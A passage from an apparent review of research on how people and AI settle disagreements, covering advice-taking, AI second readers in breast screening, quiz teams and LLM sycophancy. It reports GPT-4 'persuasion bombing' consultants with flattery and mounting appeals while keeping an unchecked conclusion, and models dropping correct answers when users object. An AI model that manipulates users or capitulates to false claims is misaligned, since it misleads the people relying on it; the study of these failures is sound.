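Berger and colleagues find that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to take advice. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 0.4, calculated from the rates in the table. The tie-breakers' answers separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better, with a d′ of about 0.5. The tie-breakers did better mostly because they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right.

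In the earlier example, people who are right 80% of the time and take advice from a 90%-accurate AI at these rates would be right 84.5% of the time, compared with 92.8% under the tie-breaking rule. To reach 92.8% by judging for themselves when to take advice, they would need a d′ of about 1.5, even if their overall willingness to take it were ideal, and that is a demanding target for training. With a 60%-accurate AI, advice would lower their accuracy to 77.7%, below the 80% they would achieve by ignoring it.

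This reluctance seems to contradict the experiments in which people readily followed wrong advice, but the form of the advice probably explains much of the difference. Most of the systems in these ten data sets gave only a verdict or a probability, while GPT-4.5's arguments led many of Jones and colleagues' participants to abandon correct answers. Teaching scepticism could therefore help people who use a persuasive chatbot but harm people who already ignore a classifier.

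### Disputes in breast screening

In British breast screening, two specialists read each scan, and if they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, other specialists arbitrate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI replaces the second specialist. The study used past scans from about 45,600 women at two London centres, and 22 specialists, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall.

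Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of initial human readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. The researchers estimate that total reading time would fall by 40% if each arbitration took five times as long as one reading. Accuracy was about the same as with two human readers: screening with AI caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. The catch rates look low because they are measured against every cancer found over the following 39 months, including many that no specialist had seen on the original scan.

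Arbitration did more good than harm by most standards. It cut false alarms in the AI group from about 5,300 women to about 1,400, but it also overruled the AI in 93 women who had cancer. In 80 of them, the cancer was found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. Of all the cancers found later in these ways, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third before arbitration, and fewer than a tenth were still flagged afterwards.

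Some of those 93 decisions were reasonable. The researchers knew the true location of the cancer in 84 of the women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. An arbitrator who finds nothing at the marked spot has good reason to reject the warning. But in 24 others, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. A second person can discard the AI's most valuable answers, because the cancers that only the AI detects are the ones people find hardest to see.

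A weaker AI can make the final decision worse. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers made the final decision after a first reading by either an AI or a radiologist. They were right 80.8% of the time after the AI and 85.0% after a radiologist. The AI alone was right 74.0% of the time, mostly because it raised many false alarms. The second readers corrected only some of its mistakes.

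*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the GEMINI study, which gave the AI a narrower role in live screening. Two people read every scan without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled their disagreements. If these readers decided not to recall a woman but the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks in view. The AI could therefore prompt another look but could not clear anyone. This suits a disease where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, although it saves no work on the first readings.

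### A summary of both views

A second person is expensive, so some designers try to help the first person weigh the disagreement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who had GPT-4's summary of both views scored close to the AI alone. The trial's main results give the AI's score as 87%, but its abstract gives 90%.

The most direct evidence of how people respond to such a summary comes from the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, because the researchers scored them both before and after. After they saw the analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The number of cases with full marks on these parts rose from 61 to 88.

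The summary may not account for all of the benefit. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first could choose whether to read the summary, and they did at least as well overall as those who received it automatically. They scored 8.9 points higher on the diagnosis and next steps. In about 10% of the cases where the doctor went first, the AI failed to display the summary. These doctors had also used generative AI more than those in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, where GPT-4 brought little benefit. Only 8% were using it for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

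A summary of two views is less useful if one has already influenced the other. The AI tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses and next steps, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer. Its list included all of the doctor's suggested steps in 52% of sampled cases when the doctor went first, compared with 24% when the AI went first.

### Trivia teams

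People handled disagreement much better in a quiz tournament. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. On the team questions, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

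| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI systems, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI system on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one, and switched from only 1.7% of their own correct answers to a wrong one. They did better than anyone could have by picking the right AI every time, which shows clear synergy.

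Several conditions made disagreements easier to settle than in the ten data sets. On about half of the questions, the players had no answer or weren't confident in it, so they had little to lose by taking the AI's answer. The questions were also open-ended, with thousands of possible answers. Two systems were unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance, so agreement between them was strong evidence that they were right. Players could often recognise a correct answer they had failed to recall. The organisers had also chosen questions that exposed different weaknesses in people and AI. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

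When one AI system backed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

When people and AI disagreed, choosing the more confident answer worked little better than chance, partly because each AI system used its own confidence scale. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and made players 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end, which suggests that people can learn which system to trust when they see the results.

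### When the AI argues back

People who doubt an AI's answer often question it, as they would a colleague. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of what can happen next. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment.

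When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it first produced more statistics and detail. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If they persisted, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A reviewer may mistake a longer defence for stronger evidence, even though the model may not have checked anything.

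The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable position. The study is also better evidence of which tactics GPT-4 used than of how often they misled anyone. Jones and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. In their experiments, a conversation with an AI persuaded people far more often than a one-line message did.

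The researchers advise staff to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies. They also suggest having a separate AI criticise the first one's output, which amounts to adding a guardrail. Checking outside sources is the soundest of these because it brings in evidence that didn't come from the model.

### When the AI gives in

Models also make the opposite mistake and drop a correct answer because the user objects. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when users asserted something false, models abandoned an initially correct judgement in 13% to 27.5% of trials, depending on the model. Asking "Are you sure?", which adds no new information, changed 4% to 11% of answers.

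*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that someone who doubts a correct answer is the person least likely to see that the AI is wrong to retract it. The user asked a sensible question, and the AI's apology leaves them surer of a mistake. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) warns that the harm can spread further when the AI is an agent, because it may build later steps on the point it conceded.

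Models that reason better can still be misled by a user's wrong answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers added a user's wrong answer, with reasons, to each problem, and every model they tested did worse. Some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable when the reasons came from another model's mistaken solution. A user could easily create this situation by pasting in a second chatbot's answer to settle a dispute. Lessons in prompting, such as the one Koyuturk and colleagues tested, have so far done little to improve people's final answers.

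Giving in helps if the model does it mainly when the user is right. Suppose the 90%-accurate AI and the 80%-accurate person from the earlier example argue when they disagree, then use the AI's final answer. If the AI gives in to 20% of wrong objections, the team loses 3.6 points of accuracy. To make up for that, the AI would have to give in to at least 45% of correct objections. If it gave in equally often to correct and wrong objections, the team would be less accurate than the AI alone.

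Some changes of answer are also reasonable. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how readily models conform relative to their initial uncertainty. An objection from someone who is usually right is evidence, and it should count for more when the model is unsure. If an AI has a 90% chance of being right and an 80%-accurate person independently disagrees, the AI still has about a 69% chance of being right. If it started at 60%, its chance falls to about 27%, and it should change its answer. A user can't tell from an apology whether the AI changed its answer for a good reason or just to agree, so the AI's first answer, given before it knew what the user thought, is usually the better one to put to a tie-breaker.
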